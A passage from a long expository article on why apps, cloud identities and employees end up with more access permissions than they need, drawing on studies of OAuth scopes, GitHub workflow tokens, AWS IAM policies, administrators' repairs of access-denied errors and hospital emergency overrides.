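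Järpehult and colleagues link the improvement to changes the services made. Facebook required websites to move by May 2015 to a new version of its interface, which it had designed partly to reduce unjustified sharing. Google closed the consumer version of its social network, Google+, in 2019. Twitter kept its policy, and in 2021 all 13 of the Twitter logins still requested personal information and content the user had created. Six also requested the right to act on the user's behalf, which Twitter's narrowest scope did not include.

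Some of these six would probably have given up that right if website owners had simply become better at judging what they needed. The timing suggests that owners asked for less mainly when a service offered or allowed less. At least one site, the blogging platform LiveJournal, asked Facebook users only for basic information in 2019 but by 2021 had returned to requesting personal information, content they had created and the right to act for them.

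### When the service offers nothing narrower

Travis CI and CircleCI test a project's code whenever a programmer changes it, so they need to read the code. Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, report that both request read-only access on the code-hosting sites Bitbucket and GitLab. On GitHub, they could only request the `repo` scope, which includes write access to all the user's repositories. The developers knew their products needed only read access, since they requested only that where they could.

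Email scopes cause the same difficulty. Li and colleagues describe an Uber feature that searches a user's email for flight confirmations so that it can suggest rides. The feature needs a handful of messages, but the only suitable Gmail scope covers all the user's messages. Zoom's Gmail add-on takes a meeting's topic from an email's subject line. Wan, Yan and colleagues point out in *Analyzing Excessive Permission Requests in Google Workspace Add-ons* that Google has no scope for subject lines alone, so Zoom also gets the text and attachments.

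Overly broad scopes may also make developers less careful. About 75% of the websites with a Twitter login requested the right to post as well as read, compared with 8% that requested more than the minimum from Facebook and 3% from Google. Twitter offered only three scopes, and even the narrowest gave access to far more than a login requires. Dimova and colleagues argue that websites therefore had little incentive to choose it. This is plausible, although some websites may have wanted to post on their users' behalf.

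Services have been slow to add narrower scopes, partly because existing apps rely on the old ones. Google has added a calendar scope that reveals only when a user is free or busy. Developers would benefit from more scopes this narrow. In a study by Li and colleagues, 100 participants were 56% to 78% less likely to refuse requests for finely limited data than the usual broad requests.

### How much of the excess comes from missing scopes

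In May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), the security start-up Offroad audited public app listings in two online marketplaces. The audit covered 1,595 listings for Google Workspace (Google's set of office apps) and 1,295 for GitHub, according to Help Net Security's *OAuth marketplace apps keep access after publishers vanish*. Offroad found that 677 apps (23%) requested at least one permission beyond their stated function. The company's headline figure of nearly one app in three covers 918 apps, because it also includes those with other warning signs, such as a publisher whose website no longer exists.

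NHI Mgmt Group's *OAuth app listings* attributes the findings to an AI agent built by Offroad, which sells identity security and so has an interest in finding problems. Help Net Security gives no error rate for the agent. The comparison with the stated function also means an app could count as excessive because its publisher wrote an incomplete description.

Offroad's chief technology officer, Philip Shteyn, told Help Net Security that about 90% of the flagged Google apps requested access that was related to their function but broader than necessary. The other 10% requested something unrelated. On GitHub, the split was about 60% to 40%. Shteyn added that in many of the Google cases the app did not use a narrower scope that existed, and that in fewer cases no scope was narrow enough.

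Wan and colleagues reached a different conclusion about who is responsible. They built a tool that installs a Google Workspace add-on, clicks through its buttons and menus, and reads its description and tutorials. The tool then uses a language model to assess which of the requested permissions the add-on's functions require. On 100 add-ons that people had labelled, the tool missed five of the 66 with excess permissions and wrongly flagged none of the other 34. It found excess permissions in 2,091 of all 3,756 add-ons (56%). The most common excess permission was the right to delete, which it found in 1,484 add-ons.

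The investigators then examined 50 of the flagged add-ons by hand and found that some requested excess access for more than one reason. In 30, Google had bundled a permission the add-on needed with others it didn't. MathType, for example, which inserts equations into documents, had to request the right to share a document in order to view and edit it. In 20, Google's scopes covered more data than the add-on's function required. Only 12 requested a permission that the developer could have left out.

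Wan and colleagues mostly blame Google's scopes, whereas Shteyn mostly blames the developers. Both can be right, because a scope can be too broad in the operations it allows or in the resources it covers. Google has no scope for editing a spreadsheet without the power to delete it, but it does have one that covers only the files a user opens or creates with the app. Developers can therefore often confine the power to delete to those files, so Help Net Security goes too far in concluding that an app that writes to one spreadsheet must accept the power to delete every spreadsheet the user can reach. About two thirds of the add-ons nevertheless requested full rights over all files.

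Some add-ons do need access to every file, for instance to search through them. The developers of the others probably did not lack information. Poor documentation misled many Android developers, but for add-ons, Google lists the permission that each function requires. The developers may have chosen the broader scope for convenience, or because they thought a later version might need it. These researchers examined apps but did not ask developers for their reasons, so the findings don't show how often developers misjudged what they needed and how often they deliberately asked for extra access.

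Requests unrelated to an app's function are easier to attribute to the developer. Offroad's examples include an automatic email responder that had access to the files, documents and calendars of its 60,000 users. Wan and colleagues found an add-on for navigating presentations that also requested permission to see, edit, create and delete all the user's text documents. The developer could have omitted that request, so Google's list of scopes cannot explain it.

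The amount of excess depends heavily on the standard of comparison, as three investigations of marketplace apps show.

| Investigators | Apps examined | Standard of comparison | Apps with excess access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offroad | 2,890 for Google Workspace and GitHub | The function stated in the listing | 23% |
| Wan and colleagues | 3,756 for Google Workspace | Each operation that the add-on's functions require, even if Google bundles it with others | 56% |
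| Li and colleagues | 62 for Google Workspace | The particular data that the functions require, even if no scope is that narrow | 81% |

The samples also differ, so the standard cannot account for the whole range. But 81% would be a poor measure of developers' foresight, because many of the 62 developers could not have requested less access.

The work of Li and colleagues also suggests that people can describe an existing app's needs quite precisely if they have a suitable tool. Their system filters data on the user's own phone or computer before the app receives it. Two of the investigators specified the access that each function of 218 apps required. One specification selected emails about flights and passed on only the travel dates. They found only six apps that the system could not support, because these had to react whenever another person did something, such as a colleague changing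 the code. The other apps needed data only at installation, when the user did something, or on a schedule, whereas an ordinary token gives access at any time. The investigators rebuilt only three apps to use the system, so some of their specifications may omit things that the real apps need.

### Defaults in GitHub workflows

Sometimes a platform sets default permissions, so nobody predicts what a particular program will need. GitHub lets programmers write workflows, which are lists of steps that it runs automatically when, for example, someone changes the code. It gives each workflow a temporary token for the repository without showing users a consent screen. Until 2023, the token could read and write almost everything in the repository unless someone had restricted it.

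Koishybayev and colleagues collected 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories and reported that 99.8% were overprivileged, because they could write to the repository instead of only reading it. This figure is the share of workflow files that left GitHub's default in place. Developers could restrict the token by adding a `permissions` line, but only about 900 files (0.2%) had one.

The researchers did not test which permissions each workflow needed. They reasoned that a system for testing and releasing code should not generally need to change that code. But they found their repositories through public records of actions that workflows had performed there, so the sample favours workflows that do more than read. A workflow that labels bug reports, for instance, has to write to the reports, but not to the code. Most of these tokens were therefore probably too broad, but the share of workflows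 that needed no write access at all is unknown.

Developers had also had little time to adopt the `permissions` line, which GitHub introduced only in April 2021, because the sample ended in July of that year. The same update let administrators make read-only access the default for a whole repository or organisation. The workflow files do not record this setting, so a few of the workflows counted as overprivileged may have been restricted by it.

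The default therefore accounts for nearly all of the 99.8%, so that figure is little evidence of how well developers judge what a workflow needs. The 900 files with a `permissions` line are better evidence, and 62% of them set the token to read-only. But the developers who wrote them had adopted a new security feature within three months, so they were probably more careful than most.

In February 2023, GitHub called its old default for workflow tokens "too permissive" and announced that new organisations would start with read-only tokens. Existing organisations and repositories kept their settings. Later that year, GitHub wrote that a significant number of workflows still had full write access because of their default settings, and it released a tool that monitors a workflow run and recommends the minimum permissions. Developers had been able to restrict their tokens for about two years by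 then, but many evidently had not, though this doesn't show whether they knew which permissions their workflows needed.

### What users remember granting

Users approve OAuth requests, so they could catch a developer's mistakes. In *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested how much users know about the access they have approved. After surveying 432 Google users, they asked 214 of them to install a browser extension that read the list of apps with access to their accounts. The researchers then asked each participant about up to three apps on their list.

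Of the 143 participants with at least one app that did more than log them in, 33% could not recall authorising at least one of the apps they saw, and 49% had not known that at least one of them had access to their account. Participants recalled authorising between 74% and 81% of the apps, depending on whether the app was their newest, their oldest or one chosen at random. Among 95 participants who had said in the first survey that they had never granted an app access to their account or were unsure, 52 had at least one app with access.

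Of the 143 participants, 61% thought at least one permission they had approved was unnecessary, and 31% were not confident that they understood at least one. These opinions are not reliable evidence that participants had granted more access than the apps needed. One participant saw no reason for a mobile game to access Google Drive, but one of the most common permissions in the study only let an app store its own settings there.

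Several participants said they trusted Google to check the app. One wrote, "It must be okay since it partnered with Google." Google does review apps before listing them in its marketplace, but the presentation add-on that requested access to every text document had passed that review. Neither reviewers nor users can be counted on to notice when developers request more access than they need.

In the study by Balash and colleagues, 79% of participants said they rarely or never reviewed the apps with access to their accounts. Some had deleted an app from their phone and assumed that this ended its access. Companies also leave unused access in place. The security vendor Material Security examined 22,332 apps connected to the Google Workspace accounts of 21 companies (*The Access You Forgot You Granted*, 2026). Nearly half had gone unused for 90 days, and over a thousand still held working tokens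 for user accounts that no longer existed. Many of these apps may have needed everything they requested when someone first approved them.

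## Cloud access rights that are granted and rarely used

Companies that rent storage, databases and computing power from a cloud provider must decide which employees and programs may use them. This takes more foresight than listing the permissions a finished app needs, because an employee's must cover work that nobody has assigned yet.

Cloud providers handle these decisions through identity and access management (IAM). An identity is a person or program that can hold permissions. Machine identities, such as apps, scripts and virtual computers, outnumber human ones ten to one, according to Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*. An administrator writes policies that allow or forbid certain actions on certain resources, then attaches them to an identity or a role that several identities can use.

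Policies can contain wildcards, which stand for any name that fits a pattern. *Permissions on the Loose* explains that on AWS, `dynamodb:Get*` allows every action whose name begins with "Get" in the database service DynamoDB, `s3:*` allows every action in the storage service S3, and `*` alone allows every action in every service. Wildcards can also stand for resources, and 354 of the 789 serverless applications in that study had a policy that covered any resource in the customer's account.

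Administrators can also attach ready-made policies that providers write for common jobs. These save effort, but they often grant more access than a particular job requires, and the provider can change them later. In December 2021, AWS mistakenly added the right to read stored files to a policy that was meant to allow access only to information about those files.

A cloud administrator can usually grant narrow permissions, unlike the developer of an app that needs a handful of Gmail messages, but choosing among so many is difficult. Microsoft counts more than 40,000 permissions across the main cloud platforms. At ten seconds each, an administrator would need about 111 hours to consider them all for one role.

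### What security companies have found

Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* used risk assessments at over 150 organisations and found that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. The 2023 report, based on over 500 assessments, says that identities used only 1% of the permissions they held. Microsoft concludes that the gap between permissions granted and permissions used has grown, but these two figures don't measure the change because the first is a share of identities and the second is a share of permissions.

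Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in 2022 that 99% of cloud users, roles, services and resources had excessive permissions, which it defined as permissions unused for at least 60 days. Palo Alto Networks says the sample included more than 680,000 identities in 18,000 cloud accounts from over 200 organisations.

More recent reports suggest the problem remains, although they measure it differently. According to Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026*, 18% of organisations have roles with seriously excessive permissions that AWS's AI services can take on. In 53%, outsiders' accounts can take on critical excess permissions. Tenable counts organisations, so a company with one bad role among thousands of well-designed ones could be included in these figures.

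Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026, updated in November) shows how long old access can last, though it gives no figure for unused permissions. Among AWS users with an active access key (a password for programs), 30% had one over three years old, up from 20% in 2023. The share for Google Cloud's machine accounts rose from about 17% to 29%, while the share for Microsoft's cloud fell slightly. Anyone who steals such a key gets whatever permissions its owner still holds.

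All these companies sell products that find or limit risky access. Microsoft advertises its permissions management tool in both of its reports, and in the second it invites readers to request a trial and run a risk assessment. If that report's data came from organisations that had sought such assessments, those organisations may have had more trouble with permissions than most. The figures could still be accurate, but the definitions behind them are worth checking.

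### Why the unit of counting matters

Unit 42's figure is a poor measure of how much excess access identities have. Suppose each identity holds 100 permissions, and each permission independently has a 95% chance of being used within 60 days. Only about 0.6% of identities would use all 100. The other 99.4% would count as having excessive permissions, even though identities would use 95% of their permissions on average.

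Microsoft's 1% has the opposite weakness, because a few very broad grants can outweigh many narrow ones. More than half the identities in its 2023 data were "super admins", with access to all permissions and all resources. If two identities each use 50 permissions, and one holds 100 while the other is a super admin on a platform with 10,000, together they use 100 of 10,100 permissions, or about 1%, although the first uses half of what it has. Microsoft doesn't say whether it pooled permissions like this or averaged across identities. Its 2021 figure suggests that low use was widespread, but an identity that did nothing at all would also have counted as using less than 5%.

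Two academic studies report enough detail to show how much the results depend on the method. D'Antoni and colleagues used three months of logs to narrow the policies of 11 real AWS roles. *Permissions on the Loose* compared the permissions of 789 applications with what their code required. The table summarises each study's results in three ways.

| Measure | 11 AWS roles | 789 serverless applications |
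|---|---|---|
| Share with any excess | 100% | 47.7% |
| Typical case | On average, 24% of a role's allowed actions remained after narrowing | Median of 9 permissions granted and 1 required |
| All permissions pooled | 5% remained (67 of 1,278) | 0.35% required (1,896 of 538,390) |

In the second study, the 184 applications with wildcards in their lists of actions held about 98% of all permissions, so the pooled figure mostly describes those applications. The other 605 held about 15 permissions each.

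Even for a single application, the result depends on whether the investigator counts permissions by application or by function. One application in the study manages a list of tasks, with five functions to create, list, fetch, update and delete them. The developer wrote one policy with six permissions for the whole application. Each function needs only one permission, apparently a different one in each case, so the application needs five of the six, a precision of 83%. But every function receives all six, so counting by function gives 5 needed out of 30, or 17%. The developer predicted the application's needs quite well but didn't divide the permissions among its functions.

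### Why the length of the log matters

A duty that arises at random about once a year has a 15% chance of arising in a given 60-day period, a 22% chance in 90 days and a 39% chance in 180 days. Most permissions for yearly duties would therefore count as excessive under Unit 42's test, even when an administrator had correctly foreseen the need for them.

Sanders and Yue provide some evidence of how many duties come up only rarely. Their logs cover 38 people at a software company over 16 months. People active in the first month used an average of 66 different actions, and those active in the last month used 63. Over the whole period, the average was 168, so a typical month showed less than 40% of the actions that people eventually used. The averages cover different groups, since some people were not active throughout, but the steady monthly figures suggest that the whole-period average is higher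 mainly because people did different things in different months.

This company let its employees do everything, so the log included requests that a stricter policy would have refused. Such a policy can also produce a figure like Microsoft's. On a platform with 10,000 permissions, these employees would use about 0.7% of their access in a month and 1.7% in 16 months. Nobody at the company had tried to predict which permissions they would need, so the low share doesn't measure how well anyone could have predicted them.

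### How much of the excess could be deliberate

Inactive identities account for some of the 99% of granted permissions that went unused in Microsoft's 2023 report. Over 60% of identities had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days. If the 1% usage figure includes these identities, and they hold as many permissions as the others, then active identities use about 2.5% of theirs. Unused permissions on an inactive identity are mostly a sign that nobody removed the identity, since even perfectly chosen permissions would now go unused.

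Rare duties explain a little more of the gap. The employees Sanders and Yue studied used about 2.6 times as many different actions in 16 months as in one. If Microsoft's figure covered a single month and the same ratio applied, the share of permissions used would rise from 2.5% to about 6.5%. This is a very rough estimate, because it combines data from different organisations and Microsoft doesn't state the period behind its 1%. Still, it suggests that inactive identities and rare duties together don't explain most of the gap.

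Deliberate hedging could explain the rest. Under the rule in the first section, a used share of 6.5% is compatible with accurate predictions if a missing permission does at least 14 times as much harm as a surplus one. That ratio is easy to believe for a service that an engineer would have to repair at night if it failed, but less so for a program that produces a weekly report.

People who work on cloud security describe developers and organisations deliberately granting more permissions than needed. In the talk *Least Privilege*, McPeak (2018), a security engineer at Netflix, says that developers use wildcards to work fast because they have incentives to ship products and features. In the patent application *Assigning Privileges In An Access Control System*, Sanders and Yue (2020) observe that some organisations accept more risk from excess permissions to avoid leaving people unable to do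 their jobs.

But someone who decided separately whether to grant each permission just in case would be more reluctant to grant the dangerous ones, because the more harm a needless grant can do, the more likely the need must be to justify it. Microsoft classifies more than half of the 40,000 permissions as high-risk, meaning they can leak data or disrupt services, yet super admins hold all of them. The developers in *Permissions on the Loose* were somewhat more careful with access to passwords and keys, though even these permissions could be cut by 77%. They also gave 93 applications permissions that could help an intruder gain further rights, but only 19 of the applications needed them.

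Many of these administrators and developers probably never estimated the chance of needing each permission. Granting everything may still have been reasonable if they thought the effort of working out a narrower list outweighed the added risk. The cost rule leaves out this effort, which may matter more than either kind of error when there are 40,000 permissions to consider.

Attaching a ready-made policy is a less extreme way to save the same effort. One of the roles that D'Antoni and colleagues examined allowed 83 actions, 80 of them through a single ready-made policy. After three months of use, their tool cut the total to 11. An administrator who attaches such a policy may know exactly what the role is for but prefer not to pick out 11 actions by hand.

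Some excess permissions have little to do with prediction. In one application in *Permissions on the Loose*, 517 of the 570 permissions (counted by function) belonged to a tool that installed new versions of the software and that the running application never called. Another application had permissions for an image-recognition service that its code never used. The developers had either planned the feature and not built it, or removed it and left the permissions in place. Even well-designed policies tend to deteriorate as an organisation changes, according to *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning for Generating Interpretable Cloud Security* (2022).

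Machine identities provide the clearest evidence that excess permissions persist through neglect. Sanders and Yue left these identities out of their 2019 study because they behave so consistently that an accurate policy can be derived from their logs. Yet Microsoft found that machine identities used less than 5% of their permissions and that over 80% of the identities were inactive. Whoever manages a program that has run for months can look up which permissions it uses, so an inability to predict its needs does not explain why it keeps the others.

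To find out how much of the excess comes from poor foresight, administrators would have to record their predictions when they grant access. An administrator might note that a permission has a 5% chance of being needed within a year. If people used about 5% of such permissions in that time, the predictions were accurate and the administrator granted the extra access as a precaution. If people used almost none, or often had to request permissions the administrator had never considered, the predictions were poor. It would also help to compare roles for which administrators chose each permission with roles built from ready-made policies.

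### Policies derived from past activity

Cloud providers offer tools that base permissions on recorded use, which reduces the need to predict them. AWS IAM Access Analyzer takes the log of an identity's recent activity and generates a policy that allows what the identity did. It also shows when permissions were last used, so that an administrator can remove those that have not been used recently. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) recommends using Access Analyzer regularly but warns that the generated policy "might be too strict" and may need loosening. Google's IAM recommender similarly suggests roles with fewer permissions, based on those an identity has used.

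For each of six roles, D'Antoni and colleagues blocked the actions that Access Analyzer listed as unused in 180 days. This reduced the number of allowed actions by 57% on average, with a range of 18% to 98%.

However, a log cannot show a need that has not yet arisen. D'Antoni and colleagues tested this by building policies from only the first part of each role's log. For six of the 11 roles, a policy built from the first 5% of requests allowed all the rest. But for one role, a policy built from the first 10% allowed only 62% of all the requests in the log. The roles that needed more data first created resources or stored data, and only later deleted the resources or moved the data. Someone who understood the job could have predicted that temporary resources would have to be deleted, even though the early log contained no deletions.

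With half the log, the policies for all 11 roles allowed every request, but several weeks of records can still miss rare duties. *Permissions on the Loose* similarly criticizes tools that rely on logs for missing the parts of a program that did not run. For example, the code that refunds a failed payment leaves no record until a payment fails.

Analysing the code avoids this problem but can miss needed permissions in other ways. *Permissions on the Loose* tested functions from its case-study applications with both the original and the reduced permissions. One function failed with the reduced permissions because the paper's tool had not detected a request the function made through a third-party library.

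### Measuring both kinds of error

The figures from security companies measure only excess permissions. Sanders and Yue also measured missing permissions in their 2018 study, which used 5.2 million AWS log entries to compare three ways of generating policies. Their patent application describes such methods. The simplest gives each person only the permissions they used during an observation period. The next groups people who behave similarly and gives everyone in a group all the permissions that any member used. The most complex trains a program on past requests, using details such as the service, the type of action and the day of the week, to predict which permissions each person will use next.

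Grouping can give an engineer a permission before they first need it if a similar colleague has already used it. A manager probably predicts a new employee's needs in much the same way. Grouping doesn't help when the whole team starts using an unfamiliar service, because nobody's history contains the relevant actions.

Sanders and Yue (2019) tested the simplest method with observation periods of 3 to 120 days. A longer period generally gives people more of the permissions they will need, but also more that they won't. They compared it with a method that finds patterns in the circumstances of each request, such as the user's location and software. With 30 days of data, this method correctly allowed more requests than the simple method did with 120 days. It also granted a smaller share of unneeded permissions than the simple method did with three days of data. An organisation can therefore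 reduce both errors by using its records better, at least when people's work continues much as before.

More history does not always help. In the same study, the second method performed better overall with 30 days of data than with 45 or 60. The differences were tiny, but old records can plausibly hurt because, according to the patent application, older permissions are less relevant to current work.

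These results probably understate how often a policy would block unusual work, because Sanders and Yue counted every request when they calculated recall, so an action that someone performs a thousand times counts a thousand times as much as one they perform once. In the first month of their data, the average person made about 9,140 requests using 66 different actions. If a policy refused ten actions that this person attempted once each, its recall would still be 99.9%. It would be 85% if each action counted once, and any of the ten refusals could have stopped a piece of work.

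## What happens when a needed permission is missing

When a policy blocks something an employee needs for work, the employee usually asks an administrator for help, and the administrator has to find the rule responsible and change it. Each of these episodes shows a need that somebody failed to predict or chose not to cover, but snapshots of unused permissions, such as those cloud security companies publish, leave them out. A careless fix can also add more unneeded access than the original grant contained.

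### Finding the cause of a refusal

*Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023) describes a real case involving vsftpd, a program that lets people download files from a server. A user tried to download a video, and the program's log showed only "Permission denied". The administrator gave everyone on the system full rights to the file, then made the user its owner, then removed the list that limited who could log in to the server. None of this helped, because the cause was a setting that blocked every file whose name matched a certain pattern. Changing the pattern would have been enough. The failed attempts left the server less secure unless the administrator undid them.

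Shen and colleagues examined every place in five widely used server programs where the code refuses access. Depending on the program, 14.1% to 64.7% of these places produced no message under the default settings. Many of the existing messages left out who had been refused, what they had tried to do, or which file or table was involved. For example, the database program PostgreSQL has 12 privileges, but about 65% of its messages didn't specify the kind of access that was missing.

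An administrator can't always fill these gaps by asking the person who complained. A website normally reaches its database through its own account, so the database refuses that account and has no record of the visitor. In most cases, the function that checked the permission had access to the missing details, so the developers could easily have put them in the message.

Even an administrator who knows the cause has to choose among several repairs. Shen, Shan and Zhou (2023), in *Multiview*, use the example of a student who volunteers to help with graduate admissions and needs to read this year's applications. The web server lets only admission officers open that folder. The narrow repair is a new rule that lets the student open this one folder. Adding the student to the officers' group is quicker, but it also lets the student open sensitive files elsewhere, such as financial records. In an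 experiment, ten people tried to solve this problem without special help. Seven chose insecure repairs, including four who added the student to the officers' group and two who let every student read the applications.

### How often repairs grant too much

*How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (Shen et al., 2017) examined how administrators had handled refusals, using cases from their online forums and mailing lists. In 38.1% of the cases, the final change granted too much access. Many of these excessive grants came from trial and error, and the paper argues that a fundamental cause is the lack of adequate feedback from the software.

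This share may not apply to refusals in general. People rarely ask a forum about a problem they can solve in a minute, so the sample probably contains unusually hard cases. But an administrator who removes all restrictions at the first complaint has no reason to ask for help, so some of the worst repairs would not appear in the forums.

The forums also spread bad fixes. Shen and colleagues mention a question about the Apache web server whose most popular answer was to turn off its access control completely. In the *Multiview* experiment, three of the ten people who worked on another problem without special help searched the web for the error message and copied a command that let every user of the system pass through the folders involved. The message was fairly informative, since it reported that a permission was missing somewhere along the path to the file.

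Two experiments tested whether better information prevents such mistakes. In the first, Shen and colleagues randomly gave half of 32 professionals the original error messages and the other half messages with more detail about the refusal. Everyone had up to 30 minutes for each of six problems taken from real cases. The group with the original messages granted too much access in 27 of 96 attempts (28%) and ran out of time in nearly a fifth. The group with the more detailed messages finished every problem and granted too much access only once.

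One of the six problems required only `REFERENCES`, an uncommon PostgreSQL privilege that a user needs to create a table that links to another. Half of the participants who saw the original message granted the user every privilege on the table, including the right to delete its contents. Some had first tried a few common privileges at random. In interviews afterwards, participants who had granted all privileges in the database problems said they would have granted only the necessary one if they had seen the improved message. Hindsight may have influenced these answers, but nobody who saw the improved message for this problem granted too much. People granted the narrow privilege when they knew which one was missing, so the excess came from ignorance rather than caution or a lack of narrow permissions.

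In the second experiment, from *Multiview*, 20 participants (11 professionals and nine graduate students) each solved five problems, some with a diagnostic report and some without. To produce the report, a program switches off access checks and retries the refused request until it finds the rule responsible. It then looks for the smallest changes that would let the request through and lists what else each would allow. A security expert judged 44% of the repairs insecure when participants had no report and 2% when they had one.

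On the simplest of the five problems, nobody made an insecure repair, even without the report. But on the admissions problem, one participant added the student to the officers' group even though the report listed the consequences. The program can list possible repairs, but the person choosing one has to know what the student is supposed to be doing.

These participants had an easier task than someone who grants permissions in advance, because the need had already arisen. Without help, they still granted too much in 28% and 44% of cases. Real administrators may do worse because a colleague is waiting and other work is piling up, or better because their own organisation's data is at risk. The investigators chose the problems in both experiments, so the percentages are less informative than the large drop in over-granting when people knew what was missing.

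### Why repairs are rarely undone

When the student's work on admissions ends after a few months, someone has to remove the access. Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, in *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (2009), interviewed 13 people who managed access to buildings or files at two universities and three non-profit organisations. They found that the people who decide who should have access usually don't operate the system. In the admissions example, the head of admissions knows when the student finishes but probably can't see who belongs to the officers' group, while the administrator can see the group but doesn't know that the student has finished.

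Six interviewees described personnel changes that should have affected people's access but that nobody had told them about. One administrator tried to solve this by sending the people responsible for each area a monthly list of who had access. Two of the recipients said they reviewed the lists only once or twice a year, and occasionally found people who should not have had access.

Exceptions for one or two people are even harder to keep track of. None of the interviewees who operated the systems liked making them, and four tried to ban them. One network administrator, asked to create a private folder for two employees, warned them that this was a one-off favour. The administrator said that exceptions are hard to remember, and that their own memory was the organisation's most complete record of its access rules. If they forget an exception, probably nobody else will know to remove it. Administrators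 who dislike exceptions may also prefer to add someone to an existing group, which keeps the rules tidy but can grant far more access.

Some organisations make access expire. One university linked its door-card system to the registrar's records, so people lost access automatically when they left. Another organisation entered temporary staff with an end date, although this occasionally locked someone out when plans changed and nobody told the administrator. A third interviewee had put keypads on laboratory doors because maintenance workers and others kept needing to get in at night, and could give them a code by phone and change it the next day. These methods work when an event or a date marks the end of the need, but a student can stop reading applications without any change in the registrar's records.

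Access rights that an employer forgets to remove can be very costly. Bauer and colleagues cite the French bank Société Générale, which reported a $7.2 billion trading loss in 2008. An employee had moved from monitoring trades to making them and had kept access rights from the old job. Those rights, and knowledge of how the bank monitored trading, helped the employee trade far beyond the bank's limits.

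The interviews also show that employees can work around a missing permission without anyone changing the rules. At the organisation that sent monthly lists, security guards kept a separate list of people they could let into certain rooms, because the administrator refused to enter exceptions in the system. Elsewhere, new employees used the accounts of people who had left. An auditor who compared permissions with use would miss the missing permissions in both cases, and would think that the former employees still needed their accounts.

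### How missing permissions lead to surplus ones

If refusals prompt administrators to add permissions and nothing prompts them to remove any, an employee can accumulate many unneeded permissions even if the original grant included none. Suppose an employee starts with 20 permissions, all of which the job requires, and then meets one refusal a month for two years. The administrator responds to 18 of the refusals by adding only the missing permission, and to the other six by adding the employee to a group that provides the missing permission and 30 others. If the groups don't overlap, the employee now holds 224 permissions, of which the job has required 44.

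The original grant included nothing unnecessary, but it left out more than half of what the job turned out to need. Precision has since fallen from 100% to about 20%. If some of the 24 later needs were temporary, even fewer of the 224 permissions are still necessary.

Broad repairs also make later mistakes harder to see. The 180 extra permissions will probably cover some needs that nobody has thought of yet, so the employee is refused less often and the administrator gets fewer calls. This gives both of them a reason to prefer a broad repair, besides the time it saves on the day.

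It is unclear how much of the excess in real organisations arises this way. The experiments suggest that repairs often grant too much, and the interviews suggest that administrators often don't hear when a need has ended. Measuring the combined effect would require the original grants and the reason for each later change, which many organisations may already have on file. Most of the administrators Bauer and colleagues interviewed kept records of who had asked for each change, typically the original emails, in case someone blamed them later.

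Organisations may not want to know the result. In *What's Wrong with Access Control in the Real World?*, Sinclair and Smith describe "organizational doublethink", in which insiders know that access control isn't working, but admitting it would expose them to liability.

Organisations can also try to supply missing permissions before anyone is refused access. Bauer, Garriss and Reiter (2011) tested methods of doing this on data from an access-control system in use. The methods correctly predicted 58% of the access that people were meant to have, and would have prevented 43% of the disruptive delays people faced when trying to get in.

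Making it easier to add a missing permission may help too. Bauer, Cranor and colleagues cite their earlier study of people who managed access to their own resources. These people gave less access with a system that let them change it quickly than they had with physical keys. This fits the idea that people have less reason to grant extra access in advance when they can easily correct a refusal.

### Emergency access in hospitals

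A doctor treating an emergency patient can't wait for an administrator to repair a rule. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* observes that care is often unpredictable and hard to fit into strict access rules, and concludes that clinicians need a way to bypass the rules in emergencies and other unexpected situations. Hospital record systems therefore often include an override, which lets staff open a record that the ordinary rules would block. The system logs each use so that someone can check it later. If the override applies only to the record in question, the employee's standing permissions stay the same, so permissions don't accumulate as they do with repairs.

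Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, analysed access logs from a hospital's electronic patient records. They found that overrides of the access controls were "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". Staff apparently relied on overrides for much of their ordinary work.

A log of overrides is better evidence of under-granting than an ordinary log, because it includes needs that the rules did not cover. Suppose staff open records 10,000 times in a week, 1,500 of them by override. If they had a good reason every time, the ordinary rules had a recall of 85%. If some staff used overrides only out of curiosity about a neighbour or a celebrity, the rules should not have allowed those accesses, and the true recall was higher.

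However, frequent overrides do not necessarily mean that the rules are bad. With an override, a missing permission delays the doctor by a few seconds instead of stopping the treatment. In the earlier example of the cost rule, a needless grant cost 2 units and a missing permission cost 100, so the threshold for granting was about a 2% chance that the permission would be needed. If an override reduces the cost of a missing permission to 3, the threshold rises to 2/5, or 40%. A hospital with an override should therefore grant less in advance and expect staff to use the override more often.

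This is a good defence when the job is familiar but its urgent variations are not. A hospital knows that its doctors will sometimes need the records of patients outside their own wards, but it can't know which doctor will need which record. Letting every doctor read every record would meet the need but remove the check on each unusual access. The defence is weaker when the same staff override the rules for the same purpose every week. If physiotherapists have to override them for nearly every patient recovering from surgery, their need is well above the 40% threshold, and the hospital has enough experience to write a rule for it.

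Routine overrides also make the log harder to check. If staff override the rules 1,000 times a day and each case takes five minutes to check, one day's overrides would take about 83 hours to review. The hospital could check a sample or look for suspicious patterns, and the possibility of a check may deter some misuse, but most improper uses would probably go unnoticed. If 980 of those overrides follow patterns that the hospital could add to its ordinary rules, adding them would leave 20 cases a day, which one reviewer could check in less than two hours.

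## Why people leave things out when they list what a task needs

When physiotherapists override a hospital's access rules every week, the hospital could have listed what they need from experience. In other cases, the person granting access doesn't foresee a need, either because they forgot something they knew or because the need depended on events they couldn't have known about. Psychologists have studied this kind of forgetting since the 1970s, though they used cars, diseases and student essays rather than permissions. Computer scientists and economists have asked whether some lists can ever be complete.

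### Missing branches in a diagram of car trouble

In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. They showed college students a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes, for cars that fail to start. It had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

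Two other groups saw trees that lacked three of the six main branches. The instructions warned everyone that the categories probably didn't cover all possibilities, so a student who noticed the missing branches should have moved their share to "all other problems". The investigators later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

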